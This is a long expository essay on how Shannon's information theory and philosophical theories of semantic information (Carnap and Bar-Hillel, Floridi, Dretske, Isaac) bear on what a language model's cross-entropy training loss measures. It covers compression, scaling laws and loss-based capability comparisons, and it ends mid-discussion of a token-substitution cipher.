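# Information and Meaning in Language-Model Training: What the Loss Measures and What It Leaves Out

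## What did Shannon mean by information, and why did he leave meaning out?

Information theory is the mathematical study of storing and sending messages. Its unit is the bit, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is correct. Its central problem is how many bits a sender needs, on average, to convey a message. The mathematician Claude Shannon founded the field in 1948 at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which worked on telegraph and telephone lines. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, now use the same mathematics. They train a model by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is a count of bits in Shannon's sense.

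Shannon defined information without reference to what messages mean. Researchers nevertheless often treat it as a measure of content, most openly when they compare models on translations of the same sentences. To judge whether this is justified, we need to distinguish a text's form from its meaning. Its *form* is the string of words or characters. Its *meaning* is what it says or, for measurement, what it has in common with its exact paraphrases and translations. For example, "It is raining" and "Il pleut" have the same meaning but different forms.

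### Surprisal and entropy

Measuring information by counting alternatives predates Shannon. Ralph Hartley, an engineer who also worked at Bell Labs, sought in *Transmission of Information* (1928) to base a measure on physical "as contrasted with psychological considerations". In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*, he starts with a sender who picks one symbol after another, each pick eliminating the symbols that the sender might have picked instead. His example was the sentence "Apples are red", where the first word eliminates other fruit and the third eliminates other colours. The example is slightly awkward for a physical measure because it relies on what the words mean, and a wire carries only the words.

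Suppose a sender picks one of 16 equally likely messages. A receiver who asks yes-or-no questions can halve the possibilities each time, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so four answers identify the message. Four is the base-2 logarithm of 16, and the choice carries 4 bits. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used the logarithm partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Adding a second card squares the number of possible patterns, which doubles the logarithm.

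When the odds are unequal, each message has its own *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability. An event of probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits, an event of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a certain event has none. *Entropy* is the average surprisal of a source that chooses among possible messages, with each message weighted by how often it occurs:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

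One of Shannon's toy languages has 16 "words" that use only the letters A to E. BEBE has probability 0.16, DEED 0.15 and EAB only 0.01. The surprisal of BEBE is about 2.6 bits and that of EAB about 6.6. The average over all 16 words, which is the entropy, is about 3.66 bits, compared with 4 if the words were equally likely. The calculation uses only the probabilities, so it makes no difference that DEED is an English word and BEBE is not. A code can save space by giving short signals to common words, as telegraph code gives a single dot to the letter E. Shannon proved that a good enough code for long runs of words can come as close as one likes to an average of 3.66 binary digits per word, but that no code can go below the entropy.

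He also proved that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three modest requirements. The measure should vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and come out the same whether a choice is made in one step or two. For example, a choice among options with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of about 1.46 bits. The same choice can be made by tossing a coin (1 bit) and then, half the time, choosing again with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits, multiplied by 1/2), which also totals about 1.46 bits. Shannon put little weight on this proof and wrote that the "real justification" of the definition would lie in its implications.

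### The engineer's reason for ignoring meaning

On his first page, Shannon granted that messages frequently have meaning, in that they refer to things or ideas, but he wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". His reason was that engineers build a line before anyone knows what people will send over it, so it has to work for every message somebody might select. The design depends on the range of possible messages and how often each one comes up.

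Telegraph companies in the 1940s illustrate this reasoning. They offered standard greetings for birthdays and anniversaries, and sent each one as a short sequence of numbers. A company could work out that this would save time from the fact that many customers wanted the same few sentences, without knowing that the sentences expressed affection. If customers had wanted a piece of nonsense equally often, the company could have used the same short sequence for it.

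Shannon treated English as a random process in which the odds of each symbol depend on the symbols before it. To imitate this, he opened a book at a random page, picked a letter, turned to another page, read until he found that letter again, and wrote down the letter after it. A similar procedure with whole words produced text that included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Nobody meant anything by those words, but Shannon found them "not at all unreasonable" as English. The same telegraph line design would suit a writer and a random process, as long as both produced the same strings equally often.

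Shannon left meaning out of his theory without denying that it exists or that someone might measure it, and he did not claim that the statistics of a text are independent of what it says. The London telecommunications engineer Colin Cherry, in *A History of the Theory of Information* (1951), also excluded meaning from the theory, along with the truth of messages. The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel soon complained that people often forgot this restriction. By 1956 Shannon was worried too, because psychologists, economists and linguists had taken up his vocabulary. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, told them that the theory's basic results were aimed in a very specific direction. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only through "hypothesis and experimental verification", since translating words into a new domain would establish nothing.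 Lombardi, Holik and Vanni (2014), in *What is Shannon information?*, still found the theory's main concepts open to debate, despite its formal precision.

### What one could say

The mathematician Warren Weaver (1949) sorted the problems of communication into three levels in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a commentary on Shannon's work. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is whether the received meaning affects conduct in the desired way. If an investor wires a broker to sell some shares, Level A concerns whether the letters come through, Level B whether the broker understands which shares to sell, and Level C whether the broker sells them. Shannon's theory applies in the first instance only to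 Level A.

Weaver explained that information in this theory measures a sender's freedom of choice, so it depends less on what the sender does say than on what the sender *could* say. He gave the example of a sender with exactly two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The transmitter can signal the first with a zero and the second with a one, and if the two are equally likely, the choice carries one bit. One bit is enough because the sender and receiver must both already have the Bible's text, and the signal only identifies which message was chosen. A message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense can therefore carry the same amount of information.

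Weaver thought it misleading, "although often convenient", to say that either message by itself conveys one bit, because the figure describes the choice between messages. Adding a third equally likely message raises the figure from 1 bit to about 1.58, even though the text of the Bible, one of the two original messages, stays the same. Meaning, in Weaver's view, does belong to the individual message.

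Later writers nevertheless assign a number, the surprisal, to a single message. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), for example, computes a code length for each *token*, the unit of text that a language model predicts, usually a word or part of one. This code length is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the sender in Weaver's example chooses "Yes" 99 times in 100 and the Bible otherwise. The surprisal of "Yes" is then about 0.01 bits, that of the Bible is about 6.6 bits, and the entropy of the situation is about 0.08 bits. If the odds are reversed, the surprisals swap. The number for a single message still depends entirely on the alternatives and their odds, and to that extent Weaver's point still holds. But he would have resisted saying that a sentence "contains" a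 certain number of bits in the way that it contains a certain number of words.

Shannon's 1948 paper connects the two usages. Shannon proved that in a long message from a statistically uniform source, the surprisal per symbol is almost certain to be close to the entropy of the source. For a book, it therefore matters little whether "information" refers to the text or to the source, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a single sentence.

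### Weaver's qualification

Weaver firmly separated information from meaning, but he also argued that the engineering theory was, "to a significant degree", a theory of the semantic level and of the level of conduct. He thought engineering could still be relevant to meaning even if meaning was irrelevant to engineering.

Weaver's most solid argument is that Levels B and C can use only the accuracy that Level A supplies. A line that can carry no more than 16 distinguishable signals can convey no more than 16 different meanings, however well the messages are worded. The theory also applies equally to letters, music and pictures, so it seemed to Weaver to reach the core of communication. He thought that a theory of meaning would need only minor additions to Shannon's diagram of source, transmitter, channel and receiver. One was a "semantic receiver", which would match the message to the capacities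 of its audience. Another was "semantic noise", for distortions of meaning that the sender did not intend. An audience, like a channel, has a limited capacity, and Weaver expected that overloading it would cause general confusion, not just the loss of the excess. He also saw promise in the mathematics of random sequences, because it deals with how each choice depends on earlier ones, and the influence of context is one of the things that make meaning hard to analyze.

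In his best-known comparison, Weaver likened an engineering theory of communication to a discreet clerk at a telegraph desk, who pays no attention to whether a telegram is sad, joyous or embarrassing but must be ready for all that come. He suggested that language, too, has to cope with everything people may wish to say and ought to handle the common cases best.

Apart from the point about capacity, these are mostly analogies, and Weaver offered some of them tentatively. For example, he reported a "vague feeling" that information and meaning might trade off against each other, like paired quantities in quantum theory. He also conceded that the theory could contribute to translation, but that a complete account would require meaning too. Still, his claim that the levels overlap has better support than he gave it, from an experiment that Shannon ran for another purpose.

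### Guessing English letter by letter

Shannon wanted to know the entropy of printed English. Published tables of letter frequencies let one calculate how uncertain the next letter is, given the one or two letters before it. With 26 letters and a space, equal odds would give about 4.75 bits per letter. Single-letter frequencies reduce this to 4.03, pairs to 3.32 and triples to about 3.1. No tables existed for longer sequences, so in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) Shannon used a person in place of a table, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics.

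In the simplest version, the subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each guess. The subject got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69%. In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the right letter came up, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

A mathematically identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the text from those numbers of tries alone (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on). The list therefore carries the same information as the passage, and its entropy is low and easy to estimate because it consists mostly of ones. If q₁ is the share of letters that take one guess, q₂ the share that take two, and so on, the entropy per letter is at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ. Shannon also derived a lower limit for an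 ideal guesser, Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.

For the main experiment he took 100 samples of fifteen letters each from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. He added a similar test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 letters. The subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. Some of the results follow (Shannon calculated the first two rows directly from letter frequencies):

| Preceding letters known | Right on first guess, per 100 | Lower bound, bits per letter | Upper bound, bits per letter |
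|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 51 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 67 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The figures are noisy, as expected with 100 guesses per row, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. He concluded that ordinary literary English has an entropy on the order of one bit per letter. On that estimate, roughly 75% of the text is redundant, meaning that it is determined by the structure of the language rather than freely chosen by the writer. In 1948 he had estimated 50%, ignoring any structure that extends beyond about eight letters.

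Shannon attributed the improvement to his subjects' knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar. He also noticed that errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where "the line of thought" has more room to branch, an explanation that already involves meaning. In the passage about the dim room, the subject needed help with the first three letters of "reading" and then guessed the rest of the word, the space and all of "lamp" without a mistake. A reader who understands that the room is dark has good reason to expect a lamp. But "reading lamp" is also a stock phrase, so habit alone might explain the correct guesses, and we can't tell from one example whether the subject relied on meaning or habit.

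Longer contexts give better evidence. Between 14 and 100 known letters, the score rose from 60 to 80 and the upper bound fell from 2.1 bits to 1.3. But a hundred letters is only about twenty words, and grammatical rules can apply across that distance. Scheibner and colleagues, who observe that Shannon's guessing game is now essentially the training objective of language models, tested four models on web text with longer contexts. At 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths were within Shannon's bounds, and they kept decreasing slowly up to about 10,000 characters. Unlike rules of spelling and grammar, a text's subject and its repeated names and phrases can extend over several pages, but the measurement does not separate the effect of the subject from that of the repetition.

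In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to tie the figure to meaning more directly. They had a language model split 925 stories into coherent passages, then split those repeatedly down to single tokens. The sizes of the pieces resembled those from a random process that cuts each passage into at most four parts. That process has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), close to the average surprisal of 2.56 nats that a model assigned to the stories. Children's stories branched less and had lower entropy, while poetry branched more and had higher entropy. But the calculation for the random process uses only the sizes of the pieces, not their content. The result makes it plausible that the organization of ideas is linked to the bit count, but it doesn't show how much of the count is due to meaning.

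All these influences enter Shannon's formula as probabilities. A reader's understanding of the story can make the next letter likely, and so can a spelling rule. The formula gives the same entropy for the same probabilities, whatever produced them. Shannon had good reason to insist on passages that the subject did not know, because someone who had memorized the Jefferson biography without understanding English would have guessed every letter on the first try.

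## How have philosophers tried to measure meaning instead?

Shannon's bits depend on how often people send each string of symbols. A measure of meaning could instead start from the situations a sentence describes. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) worked out the first detailed theory of this kind in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. Their theory covers only declarative sentences. It deals with the content of a sentence and leaves out what the speaker intended by it and how a listener understood it.

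### Counting what a sentence rules out

Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. The census taker records whether each person is male or female, and young or old. Each person is one of four kinds, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible communities. A sentence that gives the sex and age group of every inhabitant, such as "a is male and young, b is male and old, and c is female and young", is a *state-description*. In general, a language with n names and k yes-or-no properties has 2ⁿᵏ state-descriptions.

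The *range* of a sentence is the set of state-descriptions in which it is true. "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves only c open, so its range has 4 members. "a is female" has a range of 32. Carnap and Bar-Hillel identified the content of a sentence with the state-descriptions outside its range, which are the possibilities it rules out. The sentence about a and b rules out 60 of the 64.

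To get from content to an amount, one has to give each state-description a weight. The simplest way is to give each of them 1/64. The weights in a sentence's range then add up to its logical probability, p, and there are two measures of how much the sentence says:

cont = 1 − p

inf = −log₂ p

| Sentence | True in (of 64) | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or a is female | 64 | 0 | 0 |
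| a is male or b is young | 48 | 16/64 | 0.42 |
| a is female | 32 | 32/64 | 1 |
| a is male and young, and b is female and young | 4 | 60/64 | 4 |
| A full description of all three people | 1 | 63/64 | 6 |
| a is male and a is not male | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined two measures, cont and inf, because their intuitions about adding up information conflicted. The amounts in two sentences seem to add up when the sentences share no content, but they also seem to add up when neither sentence makes the other more or less likely. "a is male" and "a is young" are independent in this second sense, but they share content, because "a is male or young" follows from each. By cont, "a is male" rules out 32 states and "a is young" rules out only 16 more, since the first sentence already ruled out the states in which a is an old woman. By inf, each sentence adds 1 bit.

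The drawback of using inf is that two sentences can carry more information together than the sum of what they carry separately. Suppose a person can be any of 64 kinds, numbered 1 to 64. "The kind is between 1 and 32" carries 1 bit, and so does "The kind is either 1 or between 34 and 64". Together they leave only kind 1, so they carry 6 bits. This makes sense because each sentence rules out all but one of the kinds that the other leaves open.

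Carnap and Bar-Hillel did not think equal weights were suitable for science. With equal weights, finding that a and b are male doesn't change the probability that c is male, so "experience cannot teach us anything about the future". They singled out an alternative that gives equal weight to each possible tally of how many people there are of each kind, regardless of who they are. There are 20 such tallies. On this weighting, "a and b are male" carries 1.74 bits instead of 2, and then learning that c is male too provides only 0.58 bits instead of 1. The amount of semantic information therefore always depends on the choice of starting probabilities, and logic alone can't determine which choice is right.

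### Why rewording makes no difference

Two sentences carry the same information exactly when they are logically equivalent, whatever the weights. Carnap and Bar-Hillel derived this from their requirement that the information in one sentence include the information in another exactly when the first logically implies the second. For example, "a is male or b is young" is equivalent to the longer "Either a is male and b is young, or a is female and b is young, or a is male and b is old". Both are true in the same 48 states, so both carry 0.42 bits.

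Shannon's measure treats them as two different messages. Suppose a clerk reports the census by telegram and sends "a is female" nine times as often as "a is not male". The surprisal of the rarer wording is then about 3.2 bits higher, while inf is 1 bit for both. (A recent measure for language models, semantic entropy, likewise counts rewordings as one message.)

Both theories nevertheless measure information as the negative logarithm of a probability, an analogy that Carnap and Bar-Hillel pointed out themselves. In their example, a man named Jones is bright with probability 1/4, average with probability 1/2 and dull with probability 1/4. Learning which he is would yield 1.5 bits on average, by the same formula as Shannon's entropy. A crude intelligence test yields 0.25 bits about the same question. The other 1.25 bits correspond to what Shannon called equivocation, the uncertainty left after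 a noisy signal arrives.

Where Shannon's formula uses the statistical frequency of a message, Carnap and Bar-Hillel use the logical probability that the world is one of the ways the sentence allows. Two sentences that allow the same set of ways therefore get the same measure, even if their wording differs.

That property is attractive for comparing texts in different languages, but it has limits. Two sentences can carry the same amount of information and still differ in content. For example, "a is female" and "b is young" both carry 1 bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel distinguished the information in a sentence, which is the set of possibilities it excludes, from the amount of information, which is a number. Their languages are also tiny, with names and yes-or-no properties but no way to express a length or a mass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of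 Information* (2005), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later extended the theory to a much richer logic. But covering all the sentences of English would require an infinite number of possible states.

The theory takes sameness of meaning as given, which is a more serious limit for measuring real texts. In the census, "female" is defined as "not male". To apply the measure to "It is raining" and "Il pleut", someone would first have to translate both into a formal language, and to do that correctly they would already have to know that the two sentences mean the same thing.

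### Empty theorems and overfull contradictions

Logically equivalent statements can also differ in meaning. "17 × 19 = 323" is true in every possible case, so it rules out nothing and carries zero bits. Given Euclid's axioms, the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point also carries zero bits, but it doesn't mean the same thing. By this measure, the conclusion of a valid proof never adds information to its premises, a consequence that philosophers call the scandal of deduction.

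Carnap and Bar-Hillel replied that their theory describes an ideal receiver, who knows all of logic and mathematics and sees every consequence at once. They compared it to the theory of ideal gases, which is useful to physicists even though no gas is ideal. They added that a theorem might still carry much "psychological" information for a particular person. Their reply is fair as a defense of measuring what a sentence adds to the evidence about the world, but it doesn't help explain what a theorem means, because the theorem about triangles means something different from the sum even to an ideal receiver.

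Contradictions cause the opposite problem. "a is male and a is not male" rules out all 64 states, so it has the highest possible cont and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wrote that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". In one of their calculations, 64 messages each rule out a different state. The first is worth about 0.02 bits. After 62 messages, two states remain, and the 63rd message, which decides between them, is worth one bit. The 64th rules out the last state, and the total becomes infinite. Shannon's theory avoids this problem because people sometimes write contradictions, and a string that people sometimes write has a finite surprisal.

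Cevolani recounts that the philosopher Luciano Floridi named this result the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox and took it as a reason to define information differently. In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, Floridi (2005) argued that information consists of well-formed, meaningful data that are also *true*. Under this definition, contradictions carry no information because they are never true.

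Floridi's main argument is that false information is like a false constable, who isn't a constable, and not like a male constable, who is. In his view, "The earth has two moons" is therefore not information about the earth's moons. He added that if falsehoods counted as information, nobody could destroy the information in an archive by inserting "not" into its sentences. Destroying it would require physically damaging the data or scrambling the syntax, which he found implausible.

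Floridi also replaced probability with distance from the actual situation. In his formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the informativeness of a statement is 1 minus the square of that distance. Contradictions and logical truths are both as far away as possible, in opposite directions, so both score zero. But a false statement can be more useful than a true one. If exactly 200 people are coming to an event, a caterer would learn more from "201 people are coming", which is false, than from "between 100 and 200 people are coming", which is true. Some philosophers therefore measure closeness to the truth instead, so that false statements can also carry information.

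Lundgren rejects the truth requirement altogether. When two witnesses contradict each other, the jury has two pieces of information and must decide which is false. Under Floridi's definition, the jury would instead have to decide which testimony was information, and we would have to wait until tomorrow to find out whether today's weather forecast is information. The constable test doesn't establish the requirement either, because a false alarm is still an alarm. Lundgren also constructs a paradox from the sentence "This is not semantic information". The sentence is well formed and meaningful, so if it is true, it meets Floridi's definition and is information, which contradicts what it says. If it is false, it fails the definition and is not information, which makes it true. Lundgren grants that the paradox doesn't conclusively refute the requirement, since defenders have possible replies,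 but he thinks each reply has drawbacks.

His solution to the original paradox is to separate *being information* from *being informative*. A contradiction can be information without informing anyone, and inserting "not" can make an archive uninformative even though it still contains information. Fresco and Michael (2016), in *Information and Veridicality*, agree that the two notions differ. They argue that information can't be required to be true if it is to help explain human cognition. They also deny that logic is a theory of inference, or that a valid argument is enough to make an inference rational. Every sentence follows logically from a contradiction, but a sensible person who discovers one in their beliefs gives something up instead of inferring everything.

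The critics seem right, at least where the aim is to measure meaning. "Il pleut" translates "It is raining" whether or not it is raining. If the measure required truth, what the two sentences share would vary with the weather. Without that requirement, a contradiction gets an infinite score, which is odd but harmless because it means only that the sentence rules out every possibility.

### Information as dependence

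Carnap and Bar-Hillel had to specify a language and its logic in advance. Other philosophers hoped to avoid this by starting from signals that depend on the world, as a fuel gauge's needle depends on the fuel in the tank. The best-known attempt is a 1981 book by Fred Dretske. In his summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) objected that Shannon's theory deals in averages, and that content cannot be averaged. We can average the amounts of information in two messages, but not their contents, such as the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

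Fred Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that something is so when the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. Because the definition includes prior knowledge, people can learn different things from the same message. For example, someone who knows that a chess knight moved to one of two squares learns where it is on hearing that it is not on one of them.

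Dretske had reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made each of two facts 0.91 probable would carry the information that each is so, but might not carry the information that both are. Information could also be lost in copying. If C carries the information that B happened, and B carries the information that A happened, then C should carry the information that A happened, but with two links of 0.91, the probability of A given C can be only about 0.83. Finally, a person who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

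Hardly any real signal is that reliable. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, made this his central objection, and Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls it the Stringency Problem. Dretske allowed that we may take some conditions for granted, such as sound wiring in a doorbell. But children sometimes ring and run away, so the probability of a visitor given a ring is still below 1. Dretske later dropped the requirement that a law of nature underlie the correlation, but he still required the correlation to be perfect.

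Dretske himself said that the information a signal carries, even a perfect signal, is not its meaning. When Herman announces that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that he won't come, but they may also carry the information that he speaks English or that he dislikes the host. On Dretske's account, information has to be true, so a lie has a meaning but does not carry the information that what it says is so. To explain how a belief can be false, he proposed that a brain state acquires, during learning, the function of carrying a certain piece of information, and that it can later fail to carry it. This raises what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the disjunction problem. If small dogs sometimes trigger a person's thought "cat", why does the thought mean *cat* and not *cat or small dog*?

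### Isaac's lists of changed odds

To avoid the Stringency Problem, Scarantino requires only that a signal make a state of affairs more or less probable in order to carry information about it. The amount of information is log₂ of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. In *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, Alistair Isaac (2018) uses the same ratio to argue that Shannon's mathematics already contained a theory of meaning. He points out that Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park developed similar mathematics during the Second World War and used it to work out what coded German messages meant.

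Suppose the chance of a fire nearby is 1 in 100, and rises to 1 in 2 when we see smoke. The logarithm of the ratio of the new chance to the old is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. If the smoke also lowers the chance of a thunderstorm from 1 in 10 to 1 in 40, the figure for thunderstorms is −2 bits. Isaac identifies the meaning of smoke with the full list of such figures, one for every event the smoke might bear on. Dretske's complaint about averages doesn't apply to this list, since the figures for fire and for thunderstorms stay separate. A weighted average of the figures is a standard measure of how much the smoke changes the probabilities overall, but it doesn't show which probabilities change.

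In Isaac's theory, signs with similar lists have similar meanings, so synonymy is a matter of degree. For example, dark clouds and low air pressure both mean rain, and their lists are similar. Isaac gets this similarity from the statistics, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory requires someone to supply the logic beforehand, and two sentences in it either have exactly the same content or do not.

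Error is the hardest thing for the theory to explain. Damp grass can smoulder without a flame, but the smoke still raises the odds of a fire, so it hasn't misled anyone about the odds. Isaac counts this as an advantage over Dretske for natural signs, but it makes it hard to see how anything could be false. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Even this deception counts as accurate, because the flash raises the odds of a predator as well as of a mate. Isaac suggests that real error might occur when the underlying probabilities change and a sign conveys outdated odds, but he leaves the details to future research. Yet someone who says that McKinley was the twenty-eighth US president (he was the twenty-fifth) is wrong even if no probabilities have changed.

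Isaac cites experiments on words by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy as evidence that the lists capture something of meaning. They counted how often words occur near each other in a large body of text, then made a list for each word using Isaac's ratio for every possible neighbour. They tested whether words with similar lists had similar meanings, partly with synonym questions from an English test for foreign learners. The most successful lists were Isaac's with every negative number replaced by zero. With the negative numbers left in, the lists did worst of all the kinds that Bullinaria and Levy tried.

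Isaac blames small samples, in which two words may by chance never appear together and so get a large negative figure. This is plausible because the advantage of the amended lists grew when Bullinaria and Levy used less text. Still, it was the amended lists that succeeded, not the ones that the theory defines. The experiments do show that word counts, without a dictionary or logic, contain enough information to identify many synonyms.

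Isaac's theory is harder to apply to sentences than to words. Carnap and Bar-Hillel can compute the content of "a is male and b is young" from its parts, as everything that either part rules out. Isaac's lists don't combine in this way, because how two events jointly affect the odds of a third doesn't follow from how each affects them separately. Every combination therefore needs its own statistics, and most sentences occur too rarely to provide them. Isaac replies that a theory of meaning need not take the form that logicians prefer. That may be true, but his theory still doesn't explain how people routinely understand sentences they have never encountered.

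Isaac also accepts that the lists relate words only to other words. In a large enough body of text, the list for "smoke" has a high figure for the word "fire". That figure would be the same even if the writers had made up every fire they described.

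## What does a language model's training loss count?

Isaac's lists record how much one word raises or lowers the odds of another. A language model does something similar for whole passages. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands, a probability of coming next. This task, *next-token prediction*, is Shannon's guessing game with explicit probabilities instead of guesses.

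To score a model on a text, a developer looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurred and converts it to a surprisal. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 3 and 2 bits. They total 6 bits, and the average, 2 bits per token, is the *cross-entropy loss*:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

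Here N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i after processing the tokens before it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/64, the model's probability for the whole text, whose surprisal is again 6 bits. Lowering the loss therefore means making the whole training text more probable. Developers often quote the exponential of the loss, called *perplexity*. In this case it is 2² = 4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

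### The part that training can reduce

Suppose writers continue "Tomorrow it will be" with "sunny" half the time, "cloudy" a quarter of the time and "wet" a quarter of the time. The entropy of their choice is 1.5 bits. A model that assigns probabilities of 1/4 to "sunny", 1/4 to "cloudy" and 1/2 to "wet" has an average surprisal of ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits, which is 0.25 bits more than it would have with the right probabilities.

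The same split works for any source. Write r(x) for the probability that the source produces x, and p(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is −Σ r(x) log₂ p(x). Adding and subtracting Σ r(x) log₂ r(x) turns this into two terms:

−Σ r(x) log₂ p(x) = −Σ r(x) log₂ r(x) + Σ r(x) log₂ [r(x)/p(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source. The second is the Kullback-Leibler *divergence* of the model from the source, the extra bits that come from using the wrong probabilities. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) states this identity for whole sequences of tokens. Since the entropy of the source doesn't depend on the model, training can lower the expected loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the source's.

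The identity applies to the source of the text, and a training set is only a sample from that source. A model that memorized its training text could bring its loss on that text close to zero, so developers also measure the loss on text they kept out of training.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of written English, so the size of the entropy term is an estimate. Researchers train many models and fit a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of training tokens D:

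L = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

The constant E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the constants of a well-known fit for language, in which E is 1.69 nats, or about 2.4 bits, per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the fit gives a loss of about 2.8 bits per token. On this estimate, nearly nine tenths of the model's loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself. The estimate is an extrapolation, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* reports that at very large scales the loss falls more slowly than such laws predict.

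### A loss in bits is a code length

A text with a total surprisal of 6 bits can also be sent as a message about 6 bits long. In arithmetic coding, the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the piece for the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens, and so on. With the three probabilities above, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/16, then 1/64. The sender then transmits a number inside the final interval, which takes about 6 binary digits, plus a bit or so of overhead for the whole text. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every token.

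How far this method compresses a text depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts it, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that developers already train language models on "a maximum-compression objective", even if they never compress a file. Large models compress text much better than ordinary programs such as gzip, according to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), which adds that the full count must include the bits needed to describe the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so compressing a short letter saves nothing if the model has to be sent with it.

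This kind of compression is lossless, so the receiver recovers the text down to the commas. A summary that kept the whole message in different words would be much shorter, but the receiver could not reconstruct the original text from it. The loss measures the information needed to reproduce the text's exact form, not just its meaning.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the main process behind modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki wants AI companies to compare their models by loss and to base shared safety standards on it. OpenAI's own loss figures come from a fixed set of its computer code that it kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss on this code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026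 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Because the code stays the same, its entropy does too, so the entire fall in loss is a fall in divergence. Losses on different collections of text cannot be compared directly, because the collections have different entropies.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't account for the second stage of training, in which models learn from feedback on their attempts at tasks. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. So what a model can do with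 a text may improve considerably while its prediction loss stays the same.

### A cipher and a synonym

If we replace each distinct token in a large body of English with its own arbitrary symbol, so that every "rain" becomes ◆ and every "the" becomes ▲, nobody can read the result without the table of replacements. Yet for any model of the original text, there is a model of the recoded text with exactly the same loss. It gives ◆ the probability that the first model gave "rain", and does the same for every other token, so the surprisal at each position is unchanged, and so is the average.

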